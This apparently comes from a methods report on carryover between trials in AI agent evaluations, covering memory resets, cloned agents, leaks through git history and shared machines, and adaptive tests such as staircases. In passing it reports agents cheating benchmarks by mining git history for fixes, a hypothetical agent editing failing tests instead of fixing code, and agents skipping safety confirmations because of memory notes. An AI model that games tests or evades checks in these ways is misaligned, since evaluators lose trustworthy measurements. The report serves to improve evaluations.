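The agent's inputs include its previous action, the reward it received and a signal that the episode has ended. Training maximizes the total reward over the whole series of episodes. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this gives the agent a reason to explore as fast as possible at the beginning so that it can earn more later. In the maze, the best strategy is to search in the first episode and go straight to the target afterwards. Algorithm distillation, a later method, trains a sequence model on records of another algorithm's learning, so the model also improves from episode to episode as its context fills up.

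Duan and colleagues also tested their agents on slot machines with ten arms, each with its own unknown chance of paying 1. Choosing arms at random earns 0.5 per pull on average. The agents earned 0.67 per pull over 10 pulls, 0.84 over 100 and 0.87 over 500, because in a longer series the reward lost while exploring is averaged over more pulls.

If a tester resets an agent's memory before every episode, the tester will see only its exploration. Suppose a maze has two arms, with a coin in one and a gem in the other, and the agent can't see which is where. It keeps its memory for five episodes, and the objects stay in place. In the first episode the agent picks an arm at random, whichever object it wants. After that, a coin-seeker goes to the coin 80% of the time and a gem-seeker 20%. Five clones that each play one episode, starting with empty activations, would give a likelihood ratio of 1,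 however they chose. One clone that plays five episodes and goes to the coin in the last four would give a likelihood ratio of 4^4 = 256 in favour of coin-seeking.

The tester can get the same evidence with resets by saving the agent's activations after the first episode and starting four clones from that state. Each clone then has the objects' locations in memory. The independence condition holds because every clone has the same history.

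Testers need to control the reward signal as carefully as the activations. Since reward is one of the agent's inputs, a tester who rewards it for reaching the coin also teaches it that reaching the coin leads to reward. Its later choices may then reflect what it learned from the test rather than what it pursued before.

*RL²* is ten years old and used small recurrent networks, but similar ideas now appear in language model training. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model writes a reflection on its first attempt at a task and uses it in a second attempt. For most tasks and models, performance was best when training also kept the reflections for later episodes. Removing that memory slowed learning in FrozenLake, a simple game about crossing ice. Because this kind of carryover is useful, testers will probably encounter it more often.

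### Comparisons of carried and cleared memory

The most direct way to measure carryover in a learning agent is to run it repeatedly on the same task under two conditions, one that keeps its memory between attempts and one that clears it. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) did this with an agent that keeps a running summary of its experience. When one variant, RSM-R, ran the same maze repeatedly with its summary carried over, it reached fewer and fewer goals, until it did worse than a version with no memory. The decline disappeared when the experimenters cleared the summary before every attempt.

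The comparison shows that the carried summary caused the decline, although it doesn't show what in the summary caused it. A tester who saw only the first series might conclude that the agent had lost interest in the goal or had never cared much about it. The effect depended on the task. In another game, in which the agent fetches keys to open doors, the same variant showed no consistent difference from the standard version over 4,000 steps.

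*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) compared kinds of memory in a language model that directs a robot's trained movement policy through chains of ten episodes. With one design, the policy carried out 53% of the commanded steps in the first three episodes but 36% in the last four. When only a written task guide carried over, the share stayed between 55% and 60%. The choice of memory can therefore create a trend across trials, but this comparison does not show how the agent would behave without memory, because both designs carried some over.

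A third experiment, in *Déjà View* (Shetty and Kreiman, 2026), isn't such a comparison, because its model has no goal to infer and its sessions had no matching condition with the memory cleared. The model was trained to remember images, for example to report whether a picture had appeared before. In sessions of 40 short trials with memory carried between them, performance changed by between −0.08 and +0.50 percentage points from the first ten trials to the last ten. This stability doesn't rule out carryover, because an effect that began with the second trial and stayed constant would already be present in nine of the first ten trials.

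### Incentives that reach into later episodes

An agent can also act now to change its own later episodes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can improve their scores by changing their later inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its users like or by making them more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist, and they asked what makes a learner start to follow it.

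Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward if it defects now | Reward if it cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current round's reward by 1/2 but lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents to maximise only the current reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. An agent fails the test if it mostly cooperates, since it is then giving up current reward for later reward.

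Agents that learned by an ordinary method almost always passed. The experimenters also tried adding population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this addition, agents in large populations often cooperated, although the reward for each round was unchanged. A cooperating learner ends up in better situations, so it tends to score well when the program picks which learners to copy. Selection can therefore favour cooperation even if no individual learner looks beyond the current round.

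Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed without such selection. In three out of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time because its successive moves were correlated. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0. It doesn't separate the effect of its current move from that of the previous one, so cooperation looks better than it is.

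Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping, which runs one copy of the environment per learner and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy, which is a rival, so selection no longer favours cooperation. Swapping brought cooperation down to nearly the normal level in most set-ups, though with ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still reached 20% in some cases. Swapping did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster and further.

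Context swapping is designed for training and doesn't make a tester's trials independent. If clone A leaves a file and clone B starts in the same environment, A's actions can affect B's trial, though not A's own next trial. The tester still has to restore the environment before each trial.

A reset stops earlier trials from affecting the current one but doesn't remove habits the agent learned in training. An agent whose training favoured investing in later episodes may do the same in a single trial, even if the tester will erase the results. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would cooperate in a trial that has no next round. A tester who assumed the agent cared only about the current reward would then misjudge its goal, even if every reset was perfect.

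### Memory size as a measure of dependence

A tester who can't clear an agent's memory might try to correct for it, which requires a model of how strongly the trials depend on one another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) consider the simpler case of independent tasks in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes the next *n* tasks without a failure, which is θ^*n* if each task succeeds with probability θ. They justify assuming independence by starting a new chat for each task, and they exclude agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools.

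To see what happens when the assumption fails, they asked a model 300 yes/no questions about short passages, all in a single conversation. The retained text grew to about 201 kilobytes. They assumed that dependence grows linearly with the size of this text, and modeled the dependence by raising the success rate on these questions from 0.915 to 0.940 and 0.945. The reliability estimates then rose smoothly, with smaller increases for the model as a whole.

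The overall score changes less than the success rate on these questions because they count for about 41% of it. An increase of 0.03 in their success rate adds about 0.012 to the total. The analysis can therefore show how much an error in one success rate would change the model's overall estimate.

Measuring a conversation's length can't show how strongly the answers depended on one another or test the assumed relationship, because a conversation gets longer whether or not the earlier answers matter. In Sonnet 5's coding runs, a short note had a far larger effect than the transcripts of ten sessions, which suggests that the amount of text is a poor guide to its effect. The experiment also used one continuous conversation and didn't involve memory carried between sessions.

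Changing the success rate also leaves out the main effect of dependence, which is how it clusters successes and failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of tasks overall, but in 95% of tasks that follow a success and only 45% of tasks that follow a failure. Its probability of completing 20 tasks in a row is 0.9 × 0.95^19, or about 34%. If the tasks were independent, an agent with the same overall rate would have a probability of about 12%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge this omission and propose models in which a hidden state changes from task to task, but they haven't built one for language models.

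### Whether to test the reset agent or the deployed one

These results leave testers to choose whether to study an agent with or without its memory. One position is that a tester should clear the memory before each trial and measure the agent's response to one query. Every trial then starts from the same known state, so the tester can multiply likelihood ratios, compare different agents and repeat the test later. If an agent with notes does something harmful, the tester can't tell whether its training or one unusual note caused it.

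The other position is that agents in actual use may never be in the reset state. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 0.4% of the everyday-life scenarios. That figure is correct, but it would badly mislead someone whose assistant had a note about skipping confirmation. Testing only agents without memory would have missed almost everything Liang and colleagues found. They conclude that safety evaluations of agents with memory should include tasks outside the scope of what the agent remembers.

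Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a goal. An agent that skips a check because of a note may have changed its goal, or it may still be trying to do what the user wants but be mistaken about what that is. The second explanation fits many of the notes, which describe the user's preferences. If it is right, the reset test measures the agent's goal, and the test with notes measures how the agent acts on that goal given the information in the notes. The tester needs both tests to predict what the agent will do.

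Definitions of software reliability already allow for this. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that the "input" to software with memory can include everything since its last restart, so a tester can treat the history as part of the query. An agent's overall result in use then depends on how common each kind of history is. If 30% of users had a permission note and the others had none, Sonnet 4.6 would act unsafely in about 24% of the everyday-life scenarios, although hardly any user would see a rate close to that.

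### Cloning from several saved histories

Testing an agent from several saved histories meets the needs of both sides. The tester can do it in four steps:

1. Collect a sample of realistic histories, either from agents in normal use or by letting the agent do typical tasks and write its own notes. Add one empty history.
2. Save the complete state after each history, including the notes and any files they refer to.
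3. Start several clones from each saved state, give them the same queries, and restore the state before every trial.
4. Analyse the results for each history separately before combining them.

The trials with an empty history show how the agent chooses after a reset, and the others show how much experience changes its choices. If the agent chooses the coin at the same rate after every history, its history probably has little effect on the choice. If the rate varies greatly between histories, a single figure for the agent would hide that variation, which is the most important result.

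The third step also keeps the test from adding to the agent's notes. Liang and colleagues did this by not giving the agent a memory tool in the second session. Restoring the saved notes before each trial lets the agent keep the tool, which is closer to normal use.

As with prompts, extra histories usually add more information than extra clones. At an intraclass correlation of 0.3, 120 trials give about as much information as 18 independent ones if they come from six histories, and about as much as 92 if they come from 60. Experiments need at least two clones per history to distinguish differences between histories from chance variation within one. More histories also make it easier to find rare problems. If none of six histories produces a harmful choice, up to 39% of all histories could still do so, at 95% confidence. With 60 histories, the limit is about 5%.

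Liang and colleagues came close to this design in their experiments on permission notes, which used notes from up to 120 separate sessions per model. However, each session was a single short chore, and their confidence intervals accounted for variation between scenarios but not between notes. Longer histories would be more realistic, but building 60 histories of ten sessions each would take 600 sessions before the test begins.

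Using histories from real users would avoid that cost, but they contain private information, and removing it changes the state being tested. The sample also has to match the agent's users, because histories from programmers show little about an assistant that mostly helps people with their letters.

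## Observed leaks between runs in test environments

Two copies of an agent with fresh conversations and empty notes can still affect each other if they use the same files, website or machine. Most published cases come from tests of agents' capabilities rather than their goals, but the leaks would work the same way in tests of goals.

### Answers in the git history

Claude's advantage on some of Anthropic's internal tests, mentioned earlier, came from the git history left by previous trials. Git history contains saved versions of a project, called commits. If an agent commits its solution and the next trial starts in the same folder, the next agent can look the solution up. Anthropic did not report how many tasks the leak affected or how much it raised the scores.

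The effect could be large. If an agent solves a task in 30% of independent trials and always commits its solution, and every later agent finds and copies it, then trial *k* fails only if all of the first *k* agents would have failed on their own. Its success rate is therefore 1 − 0.7^*k*, which is 30% for the first trial, 51% for the second and 97% for the tenth. The average over ten trials is 77%, more than twice the agent's real rate.

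Leftover files can also distort a test of an agent's goals, especially if the tester judges each trial by the final state of the environment. Anthropic recommends grading what an agent produced over grading the path it took, which is sensible if every trial starts clean. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a coding agent takes shortcuts, such as editing a failing test instead of fixing the code. A shortcut-taker edits the test in 80% of trials and a careful agent in 20%. The first clone edits the test, and nobody restores it. The next four clones find every test passing and change nothing, but a tester who inspects the test file after each trial records five edits. As with the copied runs in the first section, treating the five edits as independent gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the agent is a shortcut-taker, when the evidence supports only 4 to 1.

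SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults described earlier, had a similar loophole that did not involve earlier trials. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describe how users of the benchmark caught agents searching a project's git history for future commits. Human developers had already fixed each fault, and the history could contain commits from after that point. CAISI searched its own logs and found that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes viewed later commits, including one that changed the tests for the fault it was working on, but had never viewed the official fix.

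Newer models may exploit fixes left in the git history more often. In an audit by Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, Claude Opus 4.8 extracted the fix from the git history in 9% of runs.

| | History left by an earlier trial | History that came with the project |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the answer | An earlier clone | Human developers |
| First trial in a series | Unaffected | Affected |
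| Restoring the starting files | Removes the leak | Brings the loophole back |
| Remedy | A new copy for every trial | Removing later commits from the starting copy |

Git can keep commits after they are deleted from the visible history, along with a log of where branches used to point, so an agent may be able to recover work that the tester believes is gone. Superconductor, a company that runs its own benchmark of coding agents, clears these remnants before each agent starts but keeps the history up to the starting version, because programmers normally have that. Copying a clean folder for each trial is simpler, provided no agent has touched the original.

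### Shared machines and misleading names

Anthropic also lists cached data and exhausted resources among the things that can link trials. A shortage of resources can make several trials fail for the same reason, and it can also carry an effect from one trial to the next. For example, if one trial fills the disk, the next may fail to save its work, and a tester might mistake this for the agent's lack of interest in the task. To deal with tight limits, Terminal-Bench's maintainers ran version 4.0 with far more time, memory and processing power than the tasks needed, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

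A shared environment can also push every trial toward the same choice. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents would choose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when the request named no provider. The agents worked under a user account named "azureuser", so the word appeared in every file path they saw. They chose Azure, and the testers could not tell whether the agents actually preferred it. Repeating the trial from the same saved state would have repeated the cue. A tester who notices the cue can remove it by using a neutral path such as "/workspace/project".

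Trials that run at the same time can directly affect one another if the clones can write to the same place. For example, one clone may read or overwrite a file that another has saved in a shared folder.

### Websites that one task changes for the next

WebArena tests agents on 812 tasks in working copies of websites, including an online shop, a forum and a software development site. Some tasks change the sites. The documentation for ServiceNow's *AgentLab*, a program for running such tests, warns that an agent working on task 323 could alter a site in a way that makes task 201 impossible.

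The usual remedy is to reset the sites between agents rather than between tasks. Under WebArena's instructions, as copied on the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, testers reset the sites after all 812 tasks. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse et al., 2024) describes software that restores the sites before each new agent, which undoes changes such as an edited user biography. Within one agent's set of tasks, the software follows a dependency graph, a list of which tasks must wait for which others, to keep known conflicts from spoiling results.

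The ordering slows testing because it limits testers to two to four tasks at a time, while a laptop could otherwise run about 20. ServiceNow lets testers switch it off and estimates that this might lower scores by 1–2%, or roughly 8 to 16 of the 812 tasks. That would matter little when comparing two agents that differ by 20 points, but the result for a particular task, such as task 201, could be completely wrong. The estimate also leaves out conflicts that nobody has listed, which would affect the results with or without the ordering.

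Resetting before every task would remove these conflicts, but one reset takes about five minutes, according to ServiceNow. For 812 tasks, that is almost 68 hours per agent if the resets run one after another. ServiceNow's *Environments*, the documentation for a revised version of the benchmark, describes smaller copies of the sites meant to shorten resets. For example, the shop shrinks from 117 to 17.8 gigabytes.

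When a tester gives an agent the same WebArena task many times, changing the task order doesn't prevent leaks between trials. If the task is to change a user's biography to a certain sentence, the biography is already correct when the next trial starts after a success. *WebArena Verified*, the revised benchmark, checks the site's stored data after tasks that should change it. This is a better test than looking for a confirmation message, but a change left by an earlier trial could still pass. If resetting the site before every trial is impractical, the tester can ask for a different sentence each time so that an old success doesn't count as a new one. However, the agent will still see the earlier sentence and may respond to it.

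### Trial order in measurements of computer speed

The best evidence on order effects, where results depend on the order of the trials, comes from tests of ordinary programs. In *Avoiding the Ordering Trap in Systems Performance Measurement*, Duplyakin, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) ran nearly 2.3 million trials on more than 1,700 servers over nine months. Each trial measured how fast a server completed a standard piece of work. The study compared 1,880 configurations, each of which was one test with particular settings on one type of server.

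Every series of trials began with a newly installed operating system and a restart. The software then chose at random whether to run the tests in one fixed order or in a newly shuffled order. If no trial affected the next, each configuration should have produced the same distribution of results in both kinds of series.

| | Memory tests | Processor tests |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 1,198 | 682 |
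| Distributions differed significantly between orders | 87% | 70% |
| Average size of the difference in mean results | 8% | 7.3% |
| 95% confidence intervals of the medians did not overlap | 81% | 56% |

Across all configurations, the intervals failed to overlap in 72%, and some differences were 50% or more. The significance thresholds accounted for the large number of comparisons. Duplyakin and colleagues conclude that order could change a study's conclusions in those 72% of configurations. Each result compares one program measured in two ways, so 72% of published comparisons between programs would not necessarily reverse, since order may shift both programs by similar amounts. The average configuration also had more than a thousand trials, which made the intervals narrow enough that even fairly small differences could keep them from overlapping.

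A test of a published file system, the software that organises files on a disk, shows why reversals may be rarer. In one task, its median score was 119,000 in the fixed order and 98,000 in shuffled orders, but its competitor scored 41,000, so the original conclusion held. The confidence interval widened from 117,000–120,000 in the fixed order to 74,000–121,000 in the shuffled ones. If the difference is real, the fixed order gave an estimate that looked precise but was too high. The evidence for a difference is weak, though, because three of the 20 comparisons in this test passed the usual 5% threshold and none would have passed the stricter kind of threshold that Duplyakin and colleagues applied to their main data.

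Few researchers guard against leaks between runs. Among 56 papers from three leading computer systems conferences, only four stated the order of their trials, and none of the accompanying code clearly randomised it. Reviewers disagreed on how many sets of code reset the system between experiments, with counts ranging from 16 to 27.

Duplyakin and colleagues advise testers to check for order effects and, if some variation is unavoidable, to use several randomised orders. Randomising keeps one test from always benefiting from its position, but the trials still affect one another, so the results become more variable. The study did not investigate why order mattered. Possible causes include stored data, memory layout and heat. These affect an agent's speed more directly than its choices, but an agent with a time limit may abandon a long route to its goal on a slow machine.

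### How common leaks are

These reports can't show how often test environments leak between trials. Anthropic gave no count, and ServiceNow based its warning on one pair of tasks and an estimate without published data. CAISI found successful solutions due to cheating in at least 0.1% of its logs from SWE-bench Verified and 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. But those agents had found newer code or solutions on the internet, so the figures don't measure leaks between trials. Cursor's 9% doesn't measure them either, because it is about answers that came with the project.

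The cases are also a biased sample, because they come from testers who looked for problems, found them and decided to publish. Copying a solution from a git log leaves a command in the transcript, but a slow disk or a changed setting might leave no obvious sign and go unreported. On the other hand, many testers already run each trial in its own container, an isolated software environment, and have nothing to report. The measurements of server speed come from a broad sample, but not of agents. Without a survey of agent tests, testers have to check their own tests for leaks.

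### Checks for leaks

If the tester has already run many series, each starting from a clean environment, the easiest check is to group the results by each trial's position in its series. In the example with the copied solution, 20 series of ten trials would give about 6 successes in the 20 first trials and about 149 in the 180 later ones. Detecting a weaker leak takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of finding a rise in the success rate from 30% to 40% between the first and second trials, the tester would need roughly 360 series. Comparing first trials with all later ones is safer than looking for a steady trend, because a leak may have its full effect by the second trial.

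Results can differ between positions in the query sequence without a leak, because later queries may be harder or something outside the test may have changed (a period effect). Microsoft notes that the software around an agent can update itself within days without the tester noticing, and recommends recording the versions of the operating system, tools, model and scaffold with every result.

Rerunning the series in shuffled order separates the effect of a query's difficulty from the effect of its position. Duplyakin and colleagues released OrderSage, a program that alternates series in fixed and shuffled order, resets the machine between them and compares the results for each test. Each trial produces one number, so a tester could record a choice as 1 or 0, although a simple comparison of proportions would be enough. Shuffling doesn't help if every trial uses the same query. It can also miss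 a leak that any earlier trial would cause, whatever its content, if most trials in both orders follow at least one other.

The most direct check is to give the same query to clones in a new environment and to clones in an environment where another trial has just finished. The clones should start with the same conversations and notes, so that only the environment differs. The tester should alternate between the two conditions, or pick one at random each time, so that outside changes affect both equally. If the clones choose differently, the environment is carrying something over. If they don't, the result applies only to the kinds of earlier trial tested.

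A loophole in the starting files affects both conditions equally, so this comparison can't reveal it, but reading transcripts can. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends searching transcripts with language models, starting with criteria that flag too much, and then having people check the results. To find leaks between trials, the models could flag any command that reads a file or commit missing from the starting copy.

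Testers can also plant a marker, as in LatticeFlow's *Session Isolation (Claude Managed Agent)*, a commercial test that shares a secret with an agent in one session and checks whether the agent knows it in the next. Passing shows only that this secret did not get through, and an edited test file or a full disk could still affect the next trial. For clones that run at the same time, where comparing positions won't help, a tester can give each clone a different secret and search each transcript for the other clones' secrets.

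## Calculations and human studies on carryover in adaptive tests

In an adaptive test, earlier responses determine the next query or when to stop. Adaptive tests need fewer trials than tests planned in full beforehand, but carryover that alters one response can also change which queries follow or when the test ends. The evidence on how much this matters comes mostly from calculations and experiments on people.

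### An agent that copies itself

In the CoinRun example, a coin-seeker heads for the coin in 80% of runs and an end-seeker in 20%. Now let the agent carry something from run to run, such as a notebook, so that half the time it repeats its previous direction and otherwise it chooses afresh. After a coin-ward run, a coin-seeker heads for the coin again with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and an end-seeker with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Five coin-ward runs in a row then have these probabilities:

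- for a coin-seeker, 0.8 × 0.9^4 = 0.525
- for an end-seeker, 0.2 × 0.6^4 = 0.026

The likelihood ratio is 20.25 to 1, while a tester who assumed independence would report 1,024 to 1.

The first run keeps its full ratio of 4, but each repeat contributes a factor of only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. A change of direction keeps the full ratio, because the agent can change direction only when it makes a fresh choice. The order of the runs therefore matters as well as the count. If the runs are independent, four coin-ward runs out of five give a ratio of 64 to 1. With copying, they give 9 to 1 if the odd run falls between the first and last runs, and only 3.4 to 1 if it comes first or last.

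Copying does not bias the average in a series of fixed length. A coin-seeker's first run is coin-ward 80% of the time. Its second run is either a copy of the first or a fresh choice, and both are coin-ward 80% of the time, so the second run is too, and so on down the series. Copying does make the average less precise. Runs that are *k* places apart have a correlation of 0.5^*k*, and five runs contain four pairs one place apart, three pairs two apart, two pairs three apart and one pair four apart. The variance of their average is larger than for independent runs by a factor of

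1 + (2/5) × (4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.125 + 1 × 0.0625) = 2.225

so five runs have an effective sample size of 5 / 2.225, or about 2.2. In a long series the factor approaches 3, and 100 runs count as about 34.

### Stopping at a lead of three

A tester can save trials by stopping as soon as one direction leads by three runs and naming the corresponding goal. Swapping every coin-ward run for an end-ward one, and the reverse, turns any series that stops with the coin three ahead into one that stops with the end three ahead. If the runs are independent, the swapped series is 4^3 = 64 times as probable for an end-seeker. An end-seeker is therefore mistaken for a coin-seeker in 1 of every 65 tests, or 1.5%. The tester's stated odds of 64 to 1 are exactly right, even though the stopping point depended on the results.

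With copying, the chance of a wrong verdict depends on the current lead and on the direction of the last run. Write *u*(*k*) for the probability that the test of an end-seeker ends in favour of the coin when the coin leads by *k* and the last run was coin-ward, and *d*(*k*) for the same probability when the last run was end-ward. An end-seeker follows a coin-ward run with another 60% of the time and an end-ward run with a coin-ward one 10% of the time, so

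*u*(*k*) = 0.6 *u*(*k* + 1) + 0.4 *d*(*k* − 1)

*d*(*k*) = 0.1 *u*(*k* + 1) + 0.9 *d*(*k* − 1)

with *u*(3) = 1 and *d*(−3) = 0, because the test stops there. Solving these equations gives:

| Lead of the coin | Last run coin-ward | Last run end-ward |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.6553 | cannot occur |
| +1 | 0.4255 | 0.1383 |
| 0 | 0.2723 | 0.0809 |
| −1 | 0.1702 | 0.0426 |
| −2 | cannot occur | 0.0170 |

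After the first run, the coin is one ahead with probability 0.2 and one behind with probability 0.8. The test therefore misclassifies an end-seeker with probability 0.2 × 0.4255 + 0.8 × 0.0426 = 0.119. By symmetry, it misclassifies a coin-seeker just as often. The tester claims odds of 64 to 1 that the classification is correct, but the true odds are about 7.4 to 1.

The tester would not notice the copying from the length of the test. Copying produces streaks that end the test early, so the average test takes 4.1 runs with copying and 4.8 without. To get the error rate back below 1.5%, the tester would have to wait for a lead of nine, which takes about 15 runs on average. Resetting the agent before every run achieves the same error rate in about five runs.

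Copying also affects tests of fixed length. If the tester names a goal by the majority of five runs, copying raises the error rate from 5.8% to 14.9%. The error rate under the stopping rule rises proportionally more, from 1.5% to 11.9%, because the rule ends the test at the streaks that copying creates.

### A bias that needs no carryover

Adaptive tests can distort averages even if every trial is independent. Under the stopping rule without copying, an end-seeker's average share of coin-ward runs per test is about 13.5%, although its true rate is 20%. About half of the tests stop after three end-ward runs, so they record a share of zero that no later run can correct.

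*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) studies tests that use earlier results to choose which option to sample next, assuming that draws from each option are independent. It proves that each option's sample average is, in expectation, at or below its true mean if the tester is more likely to return to an option when its results so far look better and a further technical condition holds. The bias arises because an option with a lucky start gets more draws, which pull its average back toward the true mean, while an option with an unlucky start gets fewer, so its average tends to stay too low.

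Their simplest example has two options and three draws. The tester samples each option once, then samples the better-scoring option again, or option 1 if they tie. If the options succeed with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂, the expected average for option 1 is too low by ½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂. If an agent goes to the coin exactly half the time on each of two kinds of level, the expected average for both would be 43.75%.

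Resets do not remove this bias, because it comes from the tester's choices and not from the agent's state. It is harmless to a tester who multiplies likelihood ratios, because each ratio depends only on the query and the agent's response. It matters when the tester reports a rate, for example that an agent took the shortcut in 44% of runs. Nie and colleagues developed a statistical correction and compared it with holding back separate data for the estimate. They also note that someone who can collect new data could simply draw a non-adaptive sample. With clones, the tester can easily do this by using the adaptive test to find the interesting queries, then running each of them a fixed number of times and reporting only these new runs.

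### Staircases

Carryover does more damage when each query depends on earlier answers. The best-studied procedure of this kind is the staircase, from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people perceive. *The Staircase-Method in Psychophysics* (Cornsweet, 1962) explains it using a person listening for clicks. If the listener hears a click, the next one is a step quieter, and if not, the next one is a step louder. After a few trials the loudness hovers around the level that the listener hears half the time, which is the threshold. The method is efficient because nearly every trial falls close to the threshold, where answers are most informative. Cornsweet estimated that 20 to 25 trials usually give a fairly reliable value for the threshold.

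A tester can use a staircase to measure how much an agent values something. In the earlier maze example, the tester would lengthen the detour to the coin by one step whenever the agent takes the coin and shorten it by one step whenever the agent refuses. The detour then hovers around the length at which the agent is indifferent, which equals the coin's value.

Suppose the agent values the coin at 10 steps and, as in that example, taking one coin raises its log-odds of taking later ones by 0.8. Each extra step of detour lowers the log-odds by 0.4, so the staircase settles at around 12, two steps too high. If a tester wants to know whether the coin is worth 10 steps or 14, the trials will on average favour neither, however long the test runs. For an agent that values the coin at 14 steps, the staircase would settle at around 16, further out than expected under either hypothesis.

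Symmetric carryover does less harm. If the agent copies its previous decision half the time, whether that was to take the coin or refuse it, the staircase stays centred on the coin's value but wanders further from it. The standard error of the average detour over 100 trials rises from about 0.5 to 0.9 steps, by an approximation that holds near the middle of the curve. The tester would get the right answer on average but would be too confident in it.

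The usual defence against order effects is to randomise the order in advance. A tester with six detours can give them to 600 clones in random orders, so that each detour comes first for about 100 clones, before any carryover exists. The order of a staircase can't be randomised in advance, because each query depends on the previous answer. A longer detour always follows a coin the agent took, and a shorter one always follows a refusal. If every staircase starts from the same length, the only trials free of carryover are at that length. Varying the starting length helps, because the first trials, which are free of carryover, then cover a range of detours.

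The standard analysis of staircase data assumes that there is no carryover between trials. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* states this assumption formally. It is the independence condition that lets a tester multiply likelihood ratios, so a staircase is sound for an agent whose state the tester restores before every trial.

A tester who cannot restore the state can at least check the assumption that trials are independent. A staircase reaches a detour of 10 steps either from below, after the agent took a coin at 9, or from above, after it refused one at 11. Without carryover, the agent should take the coin at 10 steps equally often in both cases. If the agent tends to copy its previous choice, the two rates would differ. This check would miss the lasting shift of 0.8, because almost every trial after the first coin has it.

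### Carryover in perception experiments

When people judge hundreds of faint stimuli in a row, earlier trials also affect their later answers. *Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions* (Fründ, Wichmann and Macke, 2014) reanalysed 187,051 trials from four experiments in which 22 observers tried to detect faint lights, patterns or tones. In the conventional model, the probability of each answer depends only on the current stimulus. Fründ and colleagues added a bias that could shift with the previous seven stimuli and responses.

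Previous trials had a statistically significant influence on 19 of the 22 observers. On average, a set of 500 trials was 77 times as probable under the model with history as under the conventional one. History accounted for 13.7% of the variation in the model's internal decision signal on hard trials, where observers were right 55% to 75% of the time, and 1.4% on easy trials. For one observer, it accounted for 48.2% on hard trials. Temkit found a similar pattern in language models, whose answers shifted most on items where their confidence was low.

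Allowing for history nevertheless lowered the estimated threshold, defined here as the stimulus strength at which an observer is right 85% of the time, by only 3%. The experiments decided at random where or whether the target appeared, so the observers' habits pushed them toward the right answer about as often as toward the wrong one, and most of the effect cancelled. The result resembles the copying agent's average in a series of fixed length.

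This reassurance may not hold for adaptive tests. Fründ and colleagues warn that the effects might well be stronger under adaptive procedures, and in untrained people, patients and animals, but they did not test any of these cases. Their observers were practised, and the data had passed the usual checks for learning and fatigue.

A correction for one kind of test may also fail in another. In the experiments by Fründ and colleagues, observers judging lights tended to switch answers between trials, while those listening for tones tended to repeat them. Most observers in the pattern experiments, who heard after each trial whether they had been right, changed their answers mainly after errors. *Quantifying effects of inattention on serial dependence in numerosity and orientation judgments*, based on three small experiments, concludes that the size and even the direction of carryover depend on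 the task, the quality of the evidence and the observer's attention. Armstrong found that the direction of carryover in language models could also change with the system prompt.

Fründ and colleagues searched the 2011 volumes of a leading neuroscience journal and a specialist vision journal and found 54 studies in which dependence between trials could matter. Researchers had checked and corrected for it in only one of them.

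A person's readiness to say "yes" can also make their perception seem better than it is in a staircase test. Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026), in *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, asked 69 adults whether they could see grey circles on a checkerboard. The standard staircase showed circles in every trial, lowering the contrast after two detections in a row and raising it after any miss. This rule settles at a detection rate of about 70.7%, where the chance of two detections in a row is one half. A modified version left out the circles in half the trials and adjusted the contrast after each block of ten, based on accuracy in trials with and without circles.

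The standard staircase gave a threshold of 44 grey levels from the background and the modified one gave 33, on a scale of 255. In simulations, Tarasi and colleagues traced differences between methods to observers' caution about saying "yes". The two staircases also define a correct answer differently, so caution may not explain the whole gap.

A tester could borrow the idea by including detours that lead to nothing. If the agent takes an empty detour more often after it has taken a coin, the habit of leaving its route has carried over. Such trials would miss carryover that raises only the agent's interest in coins.

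### Interleaved staircases

Cornsweet's main worry was that subjects can figure out how the staircase works. After four "no" answers in a row, a listener knows that the next click will be louder, and this may change the answer. A listener could even stop listening and alternate "yes" and "no", which keeps the loudness around one level and produces a record that looks like a real threshold.

The remedy was to run two staircases at once, one starting loud and the other quiet, and to choose at random which one supplies the next click. A listener who ignores the clicks can no longer keep both staircases level, because each receives a random mixture of the answers and drifts. Cornsweet argued that if the staircases come together and stay together, the listener must be responding to the clicks. The paper supports this with example records rather than a controlled comparison of single and double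 staircases.

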